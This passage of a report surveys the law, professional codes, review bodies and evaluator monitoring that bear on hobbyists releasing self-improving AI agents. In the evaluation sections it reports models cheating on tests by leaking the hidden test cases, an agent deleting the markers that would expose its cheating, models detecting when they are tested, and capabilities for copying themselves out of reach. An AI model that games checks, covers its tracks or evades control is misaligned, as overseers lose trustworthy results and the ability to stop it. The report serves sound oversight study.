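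The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The European Commission also allows for exceptions, such as an unusually capable model that falls below the general-purpose threshold. But few modifications currently reach the limit, and a hobbyist's training run won't.

The Commission calls computation an imperfect proxy for what a model can do, and it is an especially poor one for self-improving agents. The Darwin Gödel Machine roughly tripled one model's score by changing only the scaffold, and no threshold based on training computation would reflect that gain. Legislators still have good reasons to use computation, because developers can estimate it in advance and a threshold spares thousands of small projects the paperwork.

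### Product liability in France

The AI Act regulates what developers do before any harm occurs, while product liability law determines who pays afterwards. France already makes producers liable for defective products without proof of fault, as Kowalski (2026) explains in a report to the Paris Bar. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the EU law behind that regime for products placed on the market after 8 December 2026 and explicitly counts software as a product.

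Claire is probably exempt from the new directive, because it excludes free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity. If it did apply, two of its rules would be relevant to her agent. A court judging whether a product is defective must consider the effect of its ability to go on learning after release, and anyone who substantially modifies another manufacturer's product and then supplies it counts as a manufacturer. If a company builds her agent into something it sells, the company is liable for the defect.

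She could lose the exemption without charging anyone. IAPP's *EU Product Liability Directive 101* (2024), a chart by an association of privacy professionals, notes that supplying software in exchange for personal data sometimes counts as commercial. She would then owe compensation even if she had been careful, and no disclaimer in her licence would protect her. She couldn't defend herself by arguing that the agent became dangerous only after release if the software was still within her control, which includes being able to send out updates. A court might also decide that the agent was defective from the start because its design allowed it to change so much.

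The directive covers injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of private data. It doesn't cover some harms an agent can do, such as damage to a person's reputation, so Shambaugh, the matplotlib maintainer, could not have claimed under it for that.

France has to write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. Houlié, a member of parliament, has questioned the justice minister about the delays in *Délais de transposition de la directive européenne 2024/2853*. The delay matters because a directive doesn't by itself let one private person sue another. Legal 500 notes that France's existing rules will continue to apply to products marketed before 9 December 2026.

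### American state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to "frontier developers", who have used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. Walter's graphics card would need about 32,000 years to perform that many. The total includes later fine-tuning, but only computation that the developer has used, so Walter wouldn't become a frontier developer by downloading an enormous model and fine-tuning it. Frontier developers must publish a report with each new frontier model and inform the state of critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

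New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, uses the same two figures and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 also uses revenue and computation thresholds.

California's SB 53 doesn't require even the largest companies to get outside approval. A large developer's framework must describe its approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risk, and its reports must state how far outside evaluators were involved. A company could probably comply while using them very little. A mandatory review for hobbyists would therefore be stricter than what California requires of companies with thousands of times their resources. This makes such a law unlikely soon, though it isn't a conclusive objection, since those companies have internal reviewers and Walter has none.

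### What still applies to individuals

Negligence law applies to developers regardless of their revenue or how much computation they use. Article 1241 of the French Civil Code makes people responsible for damage they cause through negligence or carelessness, and the product liability directive preserves such claims. California's Civil Code makes people responsible for injuries that result from a lack of "ordinary care or skill". These rules resemble the moral duty of care that Wolf and colleagues describe, but the victim has to prove the case in court.

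Neither rule requires a careful person to consult someone before releasing an agent, but whether the developer did so can still affect the outcome. If a competent reviewer would have noticed within an hour that the agent stored passwords as plain text, Walter will find it harder to claim that he took ordinary care. Asking an expert and ignoring a clear warning would probably leave him worse off than never asking, because the warning would prove that he knew about the problem. This gives developers a bad reason to avoid advice, but those who intend to act on it take little risk by asking.

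California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, also bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that it caused the harm autonomously. Walter therefore can't blame the agent for rewriting itself, but he can still argue that he was careful, that nobody could have foreseen the harm or that a user caused it. The disclaimer in a typical open-source licence may protect him against claims from people who accepted it, but not from a stranger who only received the agent's emails.

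Few victims are likely to sue. They may not know who wrote the agent, American courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses, and a hobbyist may have no money to pay damages.

Computer misuse law mainly punishes deliberate acts. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access computers without authorisation, or to knowingly send out a program in order to damage them. An honest developer whose agent unexpectedly breaks into a server probably lacks the necessary intent, but would find that harder to argue the second time. French law also prohibits making available a program designed or specially adapted for breaking into computer systems, unless there is a legitimate reason such as research or security. A general assistant doesn't fit that description, but an agent that Claire had trained specifically to find and exploit weaknesses might.

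Data protection law can require a developer to consult a regulator. If Claire ran the agent on her own server for other people, she would probably be responsible for how it handles their personal data. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, she would have to assess the processing beforehand if it was likely to be high-risk. If the risk would remain high despite her safeguards, she would have to consult the data protection authority before starting. Publishing code for others to run on their own machines doesn't usually create this duty.

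Private terms apply to more developers than any of these laws. OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone modify and redistribute the model without asking permission. Some other open-weight models have stricter licences that list forbidden uses. If Claire produced her training examples with a company's hosted model, she has to check that company's terms, which often forbid using its output to build competing models. GitHub prohibits content that directly supports unlawful attacks or malware campaigns, but allows security research that could also help attackers.

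Model providers and code hosts generally enforce these terms after publication, by closing accounts or removing files, as Hugging Face did with GPT-4chan. None of the standard terms requires an ordinary developer to get an independent safety review before publishing.

### The ACM and IEEE codes

Two large professional associations have codes of ethics that cover this kind of work. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), whose members are mostly computer scientists and programmers, adopted its current code in 2018. Under the code, developers should thoroughly evaluate systems and their impacts, including possible risks, and take "extraordinary care" with machine learning. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, developers should reassess them frequently as the system evolves in use, or not deploy it. A self-improving agent is almost exactly this kind of system, and Claire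 can't easily keep reassessing its risks once thousands of copies are changing on other people's computers.

The code also requires members to report signs of danger. Anything that might result in major risk must go to "appropriate parties", which the code doesn't name. An employee would usually take it to a manager first, but Claire doesn't have one.

The code of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), revised in 2020, commits members to putting public safety first and to promptly disclosing factors that might endanger the public. An older code that the Association for Computing Machinery and the IEEE's Computer Society jointly adopted for software engineers is more specific about release, directing engineers to approve software only if they have a well-founded belief that it is safe and has passed appropriate tests.

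Most of these provisions require developers to assess a system or to disclose a danger they already know about. Claire could satisfy them by testing the agent on her own, finding nothing wrong and publishing it. But her own assessment won't correct an error in her judgement, which is the problem under the unilateralist's curse.

Professional codes partly support a duty to consult others. The ACM tells computing professionals to seek review from peers and stakeholders "whenever appropriate", and IEEE members promise to "seek, accept, and offer honest criticism of technical work". A programmer in a company can meet these standards by asking a colleague, but a developer working alone has to ask somebody outside. She can still decide when a review is appropriate and whether to take the advice, and neither code requires her to consult an official body.

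The IEEE's code binds its members. The ACM addresses its code to all current and aspiring computing professionals, including students, but it can discipline only its members. Neither association can penalise a hobbyist who never joined. Both investigate complaints, and the most either can do is expel someone. Unlike a doctor who loses a licence, an expelled programmer can go on working and publishing.

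## Whom can an independent developer consult, and what can they do for one?

Suppose Claire takes the professional codes seriously and seeks criticism of her self-improving agent before publishing it. The organisations best equipped to test it work mainly with large companies. Those that answer enquiries from the public mostly explain the law or handle flaws in particular software.

### Evaluators and government institutes

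METR is the obvious place to ask about a self-improving agent. It is a non-profit that studies the most advanced AI agents to find out whether their developers are on track to lose control of them, and it has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. It relies mostly on donations and has taken no funding from AI companies, though they give it free use of their models. But it advertises no service for individuals, and its *Contact Us* page gives only an email address for general enquiries. Claire can write to it, but she can't count on a test or even a reply.

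Companies were not automatically entitled to METR's time either. METR explained in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that its early pre-release work consisted of informal pilots and that it did not yet have the formal access agreements it thought evaluators needed.

METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. These rules cover information such as METR's non-public access to models and its relationships with laboratories. Before emailing METR anything sensitive, Claire should ask whether the rules would also cover an unsolicited email.

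The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading AI systems before and after release. Its *About* page lists more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. Its *AI Security Institute* page describes its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. Neither page mentions help for hobbyists. Focusing on leading systems is a reasonable use of public money, since thousands of hobby agents may run on one company's model, and testing that model protects more people than testing any one agent. AISI also gives away Inspect, its software for running tests. Claire can use it on her own agent, and a reviewer can then repeat the same test.

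The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce. In 2025 the department described it as industry's main point of contact in government for testing commercial AI systems. That description doesn't seem to fit Walter, who gives his agent away, but he can still write to CAISI.

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises companies that provide general-purpose models. Claire's training run is far too small to make her one of them, but she can send a question to the AI Act Service Desk, which the Commission opened in October 2025 to explain the Act. The desk might tell her how to disclose that her agent is an AI system, but it won't tell her whether the agent is safe.

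The Partnership on AI, which Salesforce consulted about its language model, has published public guidance on releasing models. Its members are organisations, so a hobbyist is more likely to benefit from the guidance than to get a meeting.

### Ethics boards and conferences

University ethics boards review their own institution's research, and American ones do not consider its effects on society as a whole. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, add that many boards decline to review AI projects because research on an algorithm does not count as research on human subjects. If Walter wanted to test his agent on volunteers, he could pay a commercial board to review the test. The board would ask whether the volunteers had consented, but it would not consider what strangers might do with the published code.

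Some universities also give advice on request. *Biomedical Scientists' Perceptions of Ethical and Social Implications* describes a service that the Stanford Center for Biomedical Ethics launched in 2005 to help biomedical scientists think through the effects of their research on society. The centre loosely modelled it on the advice that hospital ethicists give to doctors. A developer outside the university has no right to such a service, but can easily send a polite letter to a local ethicist or computer security researcher.

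Some AI conferences, including NeurIPS, one of the largest, ask ethics reviewers to examine papers that the ordinary reviewers flag. A hobbyist can submit a paper without belonging to any institution. But the reviewers see the paper only after the work is finished, they don't run the agent, and the conference publishes accepted papers. This makes the review a poor fit for a developer who is still deciding whether to publish.

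### Reporting flaws and reporting capabilities

Computer security has a well-established process for handling dangerous information, called coordinated disclosure. Somebody who finds a flaw in a program tells its maker privately, the maker repairs it, and the details are published afterwards. If the maker doesn't answer, or the flaw affects many products, a response centre can step in. The best known is the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which accepts reports from anyone and normally publishes them after 45 days, whether or not a repair exists. Claire could report to it if her agent found a security flaw in a popular web browser.

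The sites that host code and models also offer some help. GitHub lets developers turn on a private channel for others to report flaws in a project, and Claire should do this before she publishes. GitHub and Hugging Face scan files for some known problems, such as malware or a password left in the code. Their staff may also give an opinion if a developer asks early enough, as Hugging Face's chief executive suggested after GPT-4chan. None of this shows how an agent will behave once someone gives it an email account.

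A dangerous capability is harder to report than a flaw because no single maker can fix it. If an agent turns out to be very good at persuading people to reveal their passwords, those who need to know include banks, email providers and the company that trained the model. In *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024) propose a system in which a "finder", who may be an independent researcher, reports the capability to a coordinator, preferably inside government. The coordinator sorts the reports and passes the serious ones to "defenders", the agencies and companies that can reduce the harm.

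In one of their invented examples, a company discovers partway through training that its model can break into critical infrastructure. The coordinator alerts the American cybersecurity agency, which checks the result. Government agencies and the company then use the model to find and repair weaknesses, so that when a hostile country builds a similar model a year later, its attacks achieve very little.

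When O'Brien and colleagues wrote, the US government had no clear place to receive such voluntary reports and offered little guidance on how to make them. They warn that people without a trusted way to report their findings may publish them too early and alert criminals. They add that proving a capability can be a crime, as when somebody makes an illegal drug to show that a model's recipe works. Walter should therefore not let his agent break into someone else's computer to show that it can.

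CAISI may now fill part of this gap for companies, but a hobbyist will often do better to go straight to a defender. If the danger comes mainly from the underlying model, the defender is the company that trained it. OpenAI and Anthropic both accept reports of safety problems from outsiders, and O'Brien and colleagues recommend that every developer of very capable models have a clear procedure for handling such reports. A company can't repair open weights that people have already downloaded, but it can still use what it learns in the next version.

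These bodies need to see different things, and some of them will show the material to other people.

| Body | What the developer has to send | Who will see it |
|---|---|---|
| University ethics board | A plan for a study with human participants | The board and its staff |
| Conference | A finished paper | Reviewers, then everyone if the conference accepts it |
| METR, AISI or CAISI | Access to the agent, if they agree to test it | The testers, on terms to settle beforehand |
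| AI Act Service Desk | A question about the law | The desk's staff |
| Partnership on AI | Nothing, to use the published guidance | Nobody |
| Code or model host | The files, or a description of the project | The host, and the public unless the page is private |
| Security response centre | Enough detail to reproduce a flaw | The centre and the makers of the affected software, then the public |

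### Does ethics review change projects?

The best evidence on whether outside ethical advice makes a difference comes from Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review, which Bernstein and colleagues set up in 2020 to cover what ethics boards leave out. Researchers who win a grant from the university's Institute for Human-Centered AI get no money until they have completed the review.

Applicants write a statement, usually a page or more, about how their project could harm society, particular groups or the rest of the world. They must also say what principles people in their field should follow to prevent such harm, and how their project's design applies those principles. Bernstein and colleagues added this second part because researchers had been naming risks and then arguing that those risks were unlikely.

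At least two academics from different fields read each proposal and rate their concern from 1 to 5. The panel meets to discuss the most worrying projects, then either passes a project or asks the researchers to respond. It recommends against funding only as a last resort.

In its first year, the panel reviewed 41 proposals. It asked for a response from all six large projects and ten of the 35 small ones, and it eventually supported every project. In 26 of the 35 small projects, panellists raised an ethical issue that the researchers had not mentioned. This is probably the most useful finding for a developer working alone, because these researchers had already tried to list the risks and knew that experts would read the list.

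It is less clear how often the advice changed anything. Researchers from 23 of the small projects answered a survey, and in 58% of the responses they said the review had influenced their project's design. Among those the panel had asked to respond, 67% said so. In interviews with 16 researchers, only four could name a specific change, though six more expected the advice to have effects later. One of the four had reorganised a project on well-being in buildings around privacy. Another researcher said the advice might have led to changes if it hadn't concerned data the team had already collected.

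The survey figures probably overstate the review's influence. If nothing changed in the twelve projects whose researchers didn't answer, the share influenced falls from 58% to roughly 38%. The researchers were also describing their own conduct, and nobody had recorded their attitudes beforehand. A few had applied to this grant programme because it included the review. Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge that the results may therefore reflect something other than the panel's advice.

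One researcher complained that the panel had pointed out problems without helping to decide whether the benefits outweighed them. A developer who asks about release needs help with that decision.

According to Stanford HAI (2024), the review had covered more than 160 proposals by November 2024, and deliberate misuse had come up as a risk in 61% of the institute's projects. One team planned a program to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic, and realised somebody could use it to design poisons. The team promised to publicise the program's proper uses and monitor how people used it, but the panel encouraged stronger measures. The researchers then consulted federal policymakers, industry leaders and other scientists, found the existing guidance inadequate, and voluntarily returned to the panel. The panel had no ready answer, and the case led it to develop a framework for dealing with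 the misuse of AI in biomedicine.

The review isn't open to Claire, but she can write the same kind of statement and show it to two people with different knowledge, such as a security specialist and someone who might receive the agent's emails. No grant depends on their answers, so the exercise will achieve little unless she delays the release until they reply.

### A free service for amateur biologists

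Amateur biologists once had a service much like the one Claire is looking for. DIYbio.org, a network for people who do biology at home or in shared workshops, opened Ask a Biosafety Expert in January 2013 after more than a year of setting it up. In *Ask a Biosafety Expert*, Bobe (2013) told the network's mailing list that he had three experts and didn't know how many questions to expect.

Anyone could send a question to *Ask a Biosafety Expert* for free. *How It Works* explains that a committee of volunteer experts chose which questions to answer and published the answers online. According to a later history of the service, the volunteers included university biosafety officers, who normally inspected laboratories and advised scientists. The Woodrow Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, supported the service with a grant.

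The service was workable largely because members of an existing profession already answered such questions every day. Each published answer could also help other amateurs with the same problem. The experts only gave advice, so nobody had to wait for their permission to begin an experiment.

The service was slow, though. In February 2014 a member of the mailing list noted that no new answers had appeared for a couple of months. Bobe replied, in *Ask a Biosafety Expert* (2014), that more were on the way and that the service now had 14 volunteers. He later reported that it had answered six questions over the past few weeks.

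Some amateurs were also afraid to ask for advice. Marc Juul objected in *Free biosafety advice kits for community labs* (2014) that the service was not anonymous and might be setting people up for a visit from the authorities. People could leave out their contact details, but the service warned that it could not guarantee complete anonymity. A developer who fears his agent is illegal may hesitate for the same reason, and a lawyer is probably a better first contact than a government institute.

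*Ask a Biosafety Expert* ran for several years and is now closed. In the closing notice, Bobe calls it an experiment and says some questions were difficult because the experts often knew little about the person's workspace. He suggests trying a local university or a professional biosafety association instead, and invites foundations interested in supporting a biosafety programme to get in touch.

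No well-known service of this kind exists for AI agents, and one would be harder to run. An expert could tell an amateur biologist how to dispose of a bacterial culture and safely publish the answer, but an answer about a self-improving agent might reveal how to build one. AI also has no large, established profession comparable to biosafety officers. An AI service would be easier to run in one respect, because a developer can send an expert the agent's settings and logs, while an amateur biologist's home lab is hard to inspect remotely.

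A local board can become familiar with the workspace it advises on. The Scientist's *DIYbio low risk high potential* describes how Genspace, the first community laboratory in the United States, recruited outside academics, officials and industry professionals in 2011 to answer safety questions and review certain projects. A club of agent developers could recruit a few outside advisers in the same way.

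### Advice from forums

When somebody on the internet forum LessWrong asked what to do after apparently building an AGI, one commenter suggested emailing one person at each of up to three leading safety organisations. The email would include precise technical results, such as benchmark scores for systems of several sizes, the computing budget and what happened during training. The commenter thought these details would show that the writer was not a crank, with little risk of spreading the method. If the writer was a crank, the emails would waste the time of at most three people.

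Another commenter recommended going through acquaintances, because people are more likely to believe a friend of a friend than a stranger. That is probably true, but it doesn't help a developer who has no such acquaintances.

Elsewhere, a commenter proposed that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Buck Shlegeris worked when he advised Leahy, set up a form for people who think they have advanced AI and are worried about ending the world with it. Somebody objected that MIRI did not work on making AI more capable and could do little with the ideas it received. The proposer answered that MIRI could give safety advice and help developers coordinate if several were building advanced AI at once. Another suggestion was that MIRI could pass the ideas on to researchers it trusted. MIRI has since turned mostly to policy and public campaigning, so it is now less suited to running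 the form. In a separate discussion, somebody alarmed by a research paper learned of a form that the effective altruism movement's community health team was running for a new group that would watch for risks from AGI.

*How to disclose a new x-risk?*, a thread that began in 2022 on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses how to report a new threat to humanity's survival. The main advice was to tell people who can reduce the danger while keeping the information from people who might exploit it. One participant said he would much rather hear a mistaken worry than see a real one spread because somebody was too nervous to contact him. Another thought that experts too busy to talk would know a junior colleague who could look into it. In January 2023 a member of the biosecurity team at Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, offered a contact form that people could use anonymously. He asked them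 to save sensitive details for a later, more secure discussion.

Routes like these go out of date quickly. Open Philanthropy, for example, changed its name to Coefficient Giving in late 2025, and a form can stay online long after people stop reading the submissions. Before sending anything sensitive through an old link, a developer should send a short test message and see whether anyone replies.

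### Many claims, few of them real

Organisations have a good reason to ignore most messages claiming a breakthrough. Suppose one receives 1,000 a year, of which five deserve serious attention, and examining each properly takes eight hours. Examining them all would take 8,000 hours, the full-time work of nearly five people.

The organisation could instead give each message five minutes. Suppose it keeps four of the five serious messages and 5% of the rest. About 54 messages remain, and the total work falls to roughly 515 hours, less than a third of one person's working year. But the organisation has discarded a serious message, and its writer will hear nothing. A developer who gets no reply therefore can't conclude that the work is harmless or the claim false.

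O'Brien and colleagues expect the same problem with official reporting. Many of the experts they interviewed thought that existing definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague. Companies unsure of what to report might report everything to avoid liability, which would overwhelm the coordinator. O'Brien and colleagues cite the American hotline for child sexual abuse material, which has had trouble with over-reporting. Companies might also report too little if they doubted that the law would protect them. Clear criteria would also help hobbyists, who could then rule out most of their worries without contacting anyone.

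### What to put in the first message

The answer on LessWrong recommends sending precise details, while the biosecurity specialist asked people to leave sensitive ones out. A developer can do both by describing the results and withholding the method. A message that somebody can assess in five minutes might include:

- the claim in one sentence, with a number, such as "with the model unchanged, my agent went from solving 14 to solving 29 of 100 tasks on a public benchmark"
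- the underlying model, the cost, and the number of attempts, including the failed ones
- the score of a version in which the part that makes improvements stayed fixed
- the most worrying thing the agent has done in testing, with a short extract from the log
- the planned release date and what would change the developer's mind.

Even if a developer shares only the results, news that an approach works at all can encourage others to try it. That is a good reason to write to three people instead of posting the results on a forum.

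A reviewer who doubts the scores can send the developer new, unpublished tasks. The developer runs the agent at home and returns its answers within an hour, which is too little time for one person to solve many tasks by hand. The reviewer learns something about what the agent can do without seeing how it works. The developer could still cheat by using a stronger model, so a good result justifies a conversation but not complete confidence.

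Some developers will fear that a reviewer will steal their idea. They can compute a hash of the design, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, and publish only the hash. Nobody can reconstruct the design from it, but the developer can later produce the file and show that it existed when the hash was published. Szilard and his friends proposed delayed printing in 1939 for much the same purpose.

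## What do safety institutes, evaluators and regulators monitor about self-improving agents?

If Claire doesn't contact these organisations, they will probably never hear of her agent. They mostly monitor what models trained by a few large companies can do unsupervised, and how much those models speed up the companies' own research. The results still matter to Claire, because most of her agent's ability comes from a model like these or from an open model that is a few months behind.

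### How long a task a model can complete

The best-known measure of autonomy is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Task length is the time a skilled person takes, and the model usually takes much less. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

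METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks it averages the times of those who succeed. A model then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which gives the chance p that the model completes a task that takes a person t hours:

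$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{\beta(\log_2 t-\log_2 h)}}$$

Here h is the time horizon, the task length t at which p is one half, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With h at 16 hours and an invented β of 0.7, the model completes 80% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 64-hour tasks.

In May 2026 METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, at 16 hours or more, and added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The main difficulty is a shortage of long tasks. Of the 228 tasks METR (2026) counted in the collection, only 31 take a person eight hours or longer. When a model completes nearly all the short tasks, the estimate depends on a handful of long ones, so an unlucky run or a wrong estimate of a task's length can change it substantially. In March, METR (2026) suggested that correcting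 for errors in task lengths might lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, but could not rule out anything from no reduction to 60%, which would lower a 16-hour estimate to about six hours.

Cheating also affects the result. METR (2026) caught OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any public model it had tested in the same kind of scaffold. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the tests it was supposed to pass. Its horizon depended heavily on how METR counted the runs in which it cheated. Automated scoring of self-improving agents has the same problem. Zhang and colleagues found that their agent had deleted the markers that would have exposed it.

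On 20 November METR published an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models are weaker at tasks that need judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. This matters for self-improvement because an agent that can't tell a good test from a bad one will have trouble choosing which of its own changes to keep.

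A time horizon measured on programming tasks doesn't apply to other work. In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) reported that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter when the model operated a computer by looking at the screen, as a personal assistant often does.

Even in programming, real work is harder than the tests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November, estimates that agents complete 46% of the company's own two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, up from 23% in March, and 35% of its four-to-eight-hour tasks. On METR's tasks, the best models reached a 50% horizon of many hours by the spring. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from data like OpenAI's that benchmark horizons greatly overstate what AI can do in practice, and that the gap is growing. The comparison is rough because the models and tasks differ, but METR warns that its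 tasks are cleaner than real jobs, so he is probably right about the direction of the error.

METR also chooses the scaffold, and Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* notes that most models run in one that METR built. This is sensible for comparing models, but Claire's scaffold can't affect the published figure. METR has measured gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight model that the self-improving system *SIA* used, and that model's published horizon will stay the same even if developers build better scaffolds around it. The Darwin Gödel Machine improved a lot through changes to its scaffold alone, so the published figure could miss a large gain.

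### Whether a model could copy itself

An agent that could copy itself to other computers and keep the copies running would be much harder to stop. Britain's AISI tests models on the separate skills this would take, such as obtaining money and computing power, moving files to a new machine and continuing to run there. AISI reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 that the best models' success rate on these tests had risen from under 5% to over 60% in two years.

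AISI cautioned that models were unlikely to complete the whole copying process in real-world conditions. For illustration, if copying took five steps and a model had an independent 60% chance of succeeding at each, it would complete all five about 8% of the time. A model that can retry failed steps will do better. But real companies also check identities, demand payment and close suspicious accounts, while a test environment contains only the obstacles its designers thought of.

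These tests also assess the model rather than any agent built on it. The hardest step for a company's closed model may be getting its weights out of a guarded data centre, which an agent built on open weights doesn't have to do. Success rates for closed models may therefore understate how easily a hobbyist's agent could spread, although that agent will usually have a weaker model.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

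The remaining capability that evaluators watch is using AI to build better AI, which is the closest to what self-improving agents do. Laboratories have tried to measure it by whether people or AI do the work and by how fast the results improve.

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude, supervised by people, led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the figure would be too high if those models overrate AI contributions. The share is also a poor measure of speed. If Claude did its 26% instantly and everything else took as long as before, the research would go only 1.35 times as fast.

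In a public report that August, Anthropic had described the speed-up from AI as substantial but less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version that METR read, and that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of the indicators in that version.

METR then sent four researchers to Anthropic for 11 weeks to investigate for itself, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). They interviewed about 15 staff and compared the scores of Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, on the company's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. Their report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), was published on 5 November. Since October 2025 the scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence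 interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and thought AI was probably responsible for most of it. It saw no bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next year, but its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more. The blogger Mowshowitz quotes the findings at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

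The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic staff using the most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. This is consistent with a doubling of the overall pace if staff mostly use AI for the tasks it does best and still have to wait for experiments to finish. The figure also came from informal polls and interviews, and people are poor judges of how long work would have taken them without help.

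Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the removal in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions, but thought that explaining what caused the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. That would be an information hazard, but McCandlish acknowledged that Anthropic also had a commercial reason for secrecy, and readers can't tell how much each reason counted.

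OpenAI's November report included more data and reached a more modest conclusion. Mother Jones writes that on a measure similar to METR's, OpenAI found only a small increase in its models' rate of progress. The companies may be progressing differently, or they may be measuring progress differently. Mowshowitz points out that the acceleration at Anthropic is clear only when one includes unreleased models, so people who watch only public releases could have missed it.

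### What an AI R&D threshold triggers

Several companies have promised in their safety frameworks to take precautions when AI speeds up their research by a certain amount. OpenAI's 2025 framework sets its highest level, "Critical", at fully automated AI research. One sign of this would be models improving by a full generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. If a model reached that level, OpenAI would have to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. At the level below, "High", the framework requires stronger security against theft of the model.

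Anthropic's threshold is roughly a doubling of the pace of progress. The 2025 version of its policy required much stronger protection for a model's weights once the model crossed that threshold. Since February 2026 the policy has relied more on published risk reports, and the company no longer promises to pause whenever its safeguards fall short.

It is hard to tell whether a threshold of two has been crossed when the best estimate is 1.9 and the interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. The answer also depends on whether one counts all of the acceleration or only the part due to AI. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) reports an estimate that about 80% of the acceleration could be due to AI. If so, AI accounts for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one, short of a doubling. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but spoke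 for herself, nevertheless took the report and the policy to mean that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) more cautiously found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold, though it agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

The company decides whether it has crossed its own threshold, and mostly decides what happens next. Its promises cover only its own models and research. If Claire's agent makes her ten times as fast at improving the agent, no company's framework requires anyone to do anything.

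### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Until recently, outside evaluators usually saw a model only when it was nearly finished. For its September test of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had ten working days of access. It looked for signs that the model would greatly speed up AI research but did not check whether Anthropic had complied with any threshold in its policies. Anthropic could edit the summary before METR signed off on it.

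Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing a model just before release is too late, because the model can do serious harm inside the laboratory long before then. Much of the risk also depends on the laboratory's own precautions, which a test of the model alone doesn't cover, and some models can detect when they are being tested.

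Anthropic responded to concerns like these in October, when its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR would have access similar to an employee's. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that the team's six members received company computers, office space and internal tools. METR can publish without Anthropic's approval, but the company can remove some information, such as customer data and details of its models' design. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes two lower levels of access. At the lowest, an evaluator such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio does a narrow review and needs permission to publish it.

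OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models secretly work against their developers. METR will examine the company's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by rewarding success) for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own monitoring missed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the work but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had pledged. For example, Apollo can publish what it learns by talking to staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can, however, say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

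These arrangements are voluntary, and the evaluators have ties to the companies. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture for its evaluation work and runs a joint business group with it. One co-author of METR's November report received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it. METR's rules would now require someone in that position to withdraw from the work.

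An evaluator inside a laboratory can see training data, internal logs and unreleased models. Hardly any of this will reveal what hobbyists are building.

### Official reports and standards

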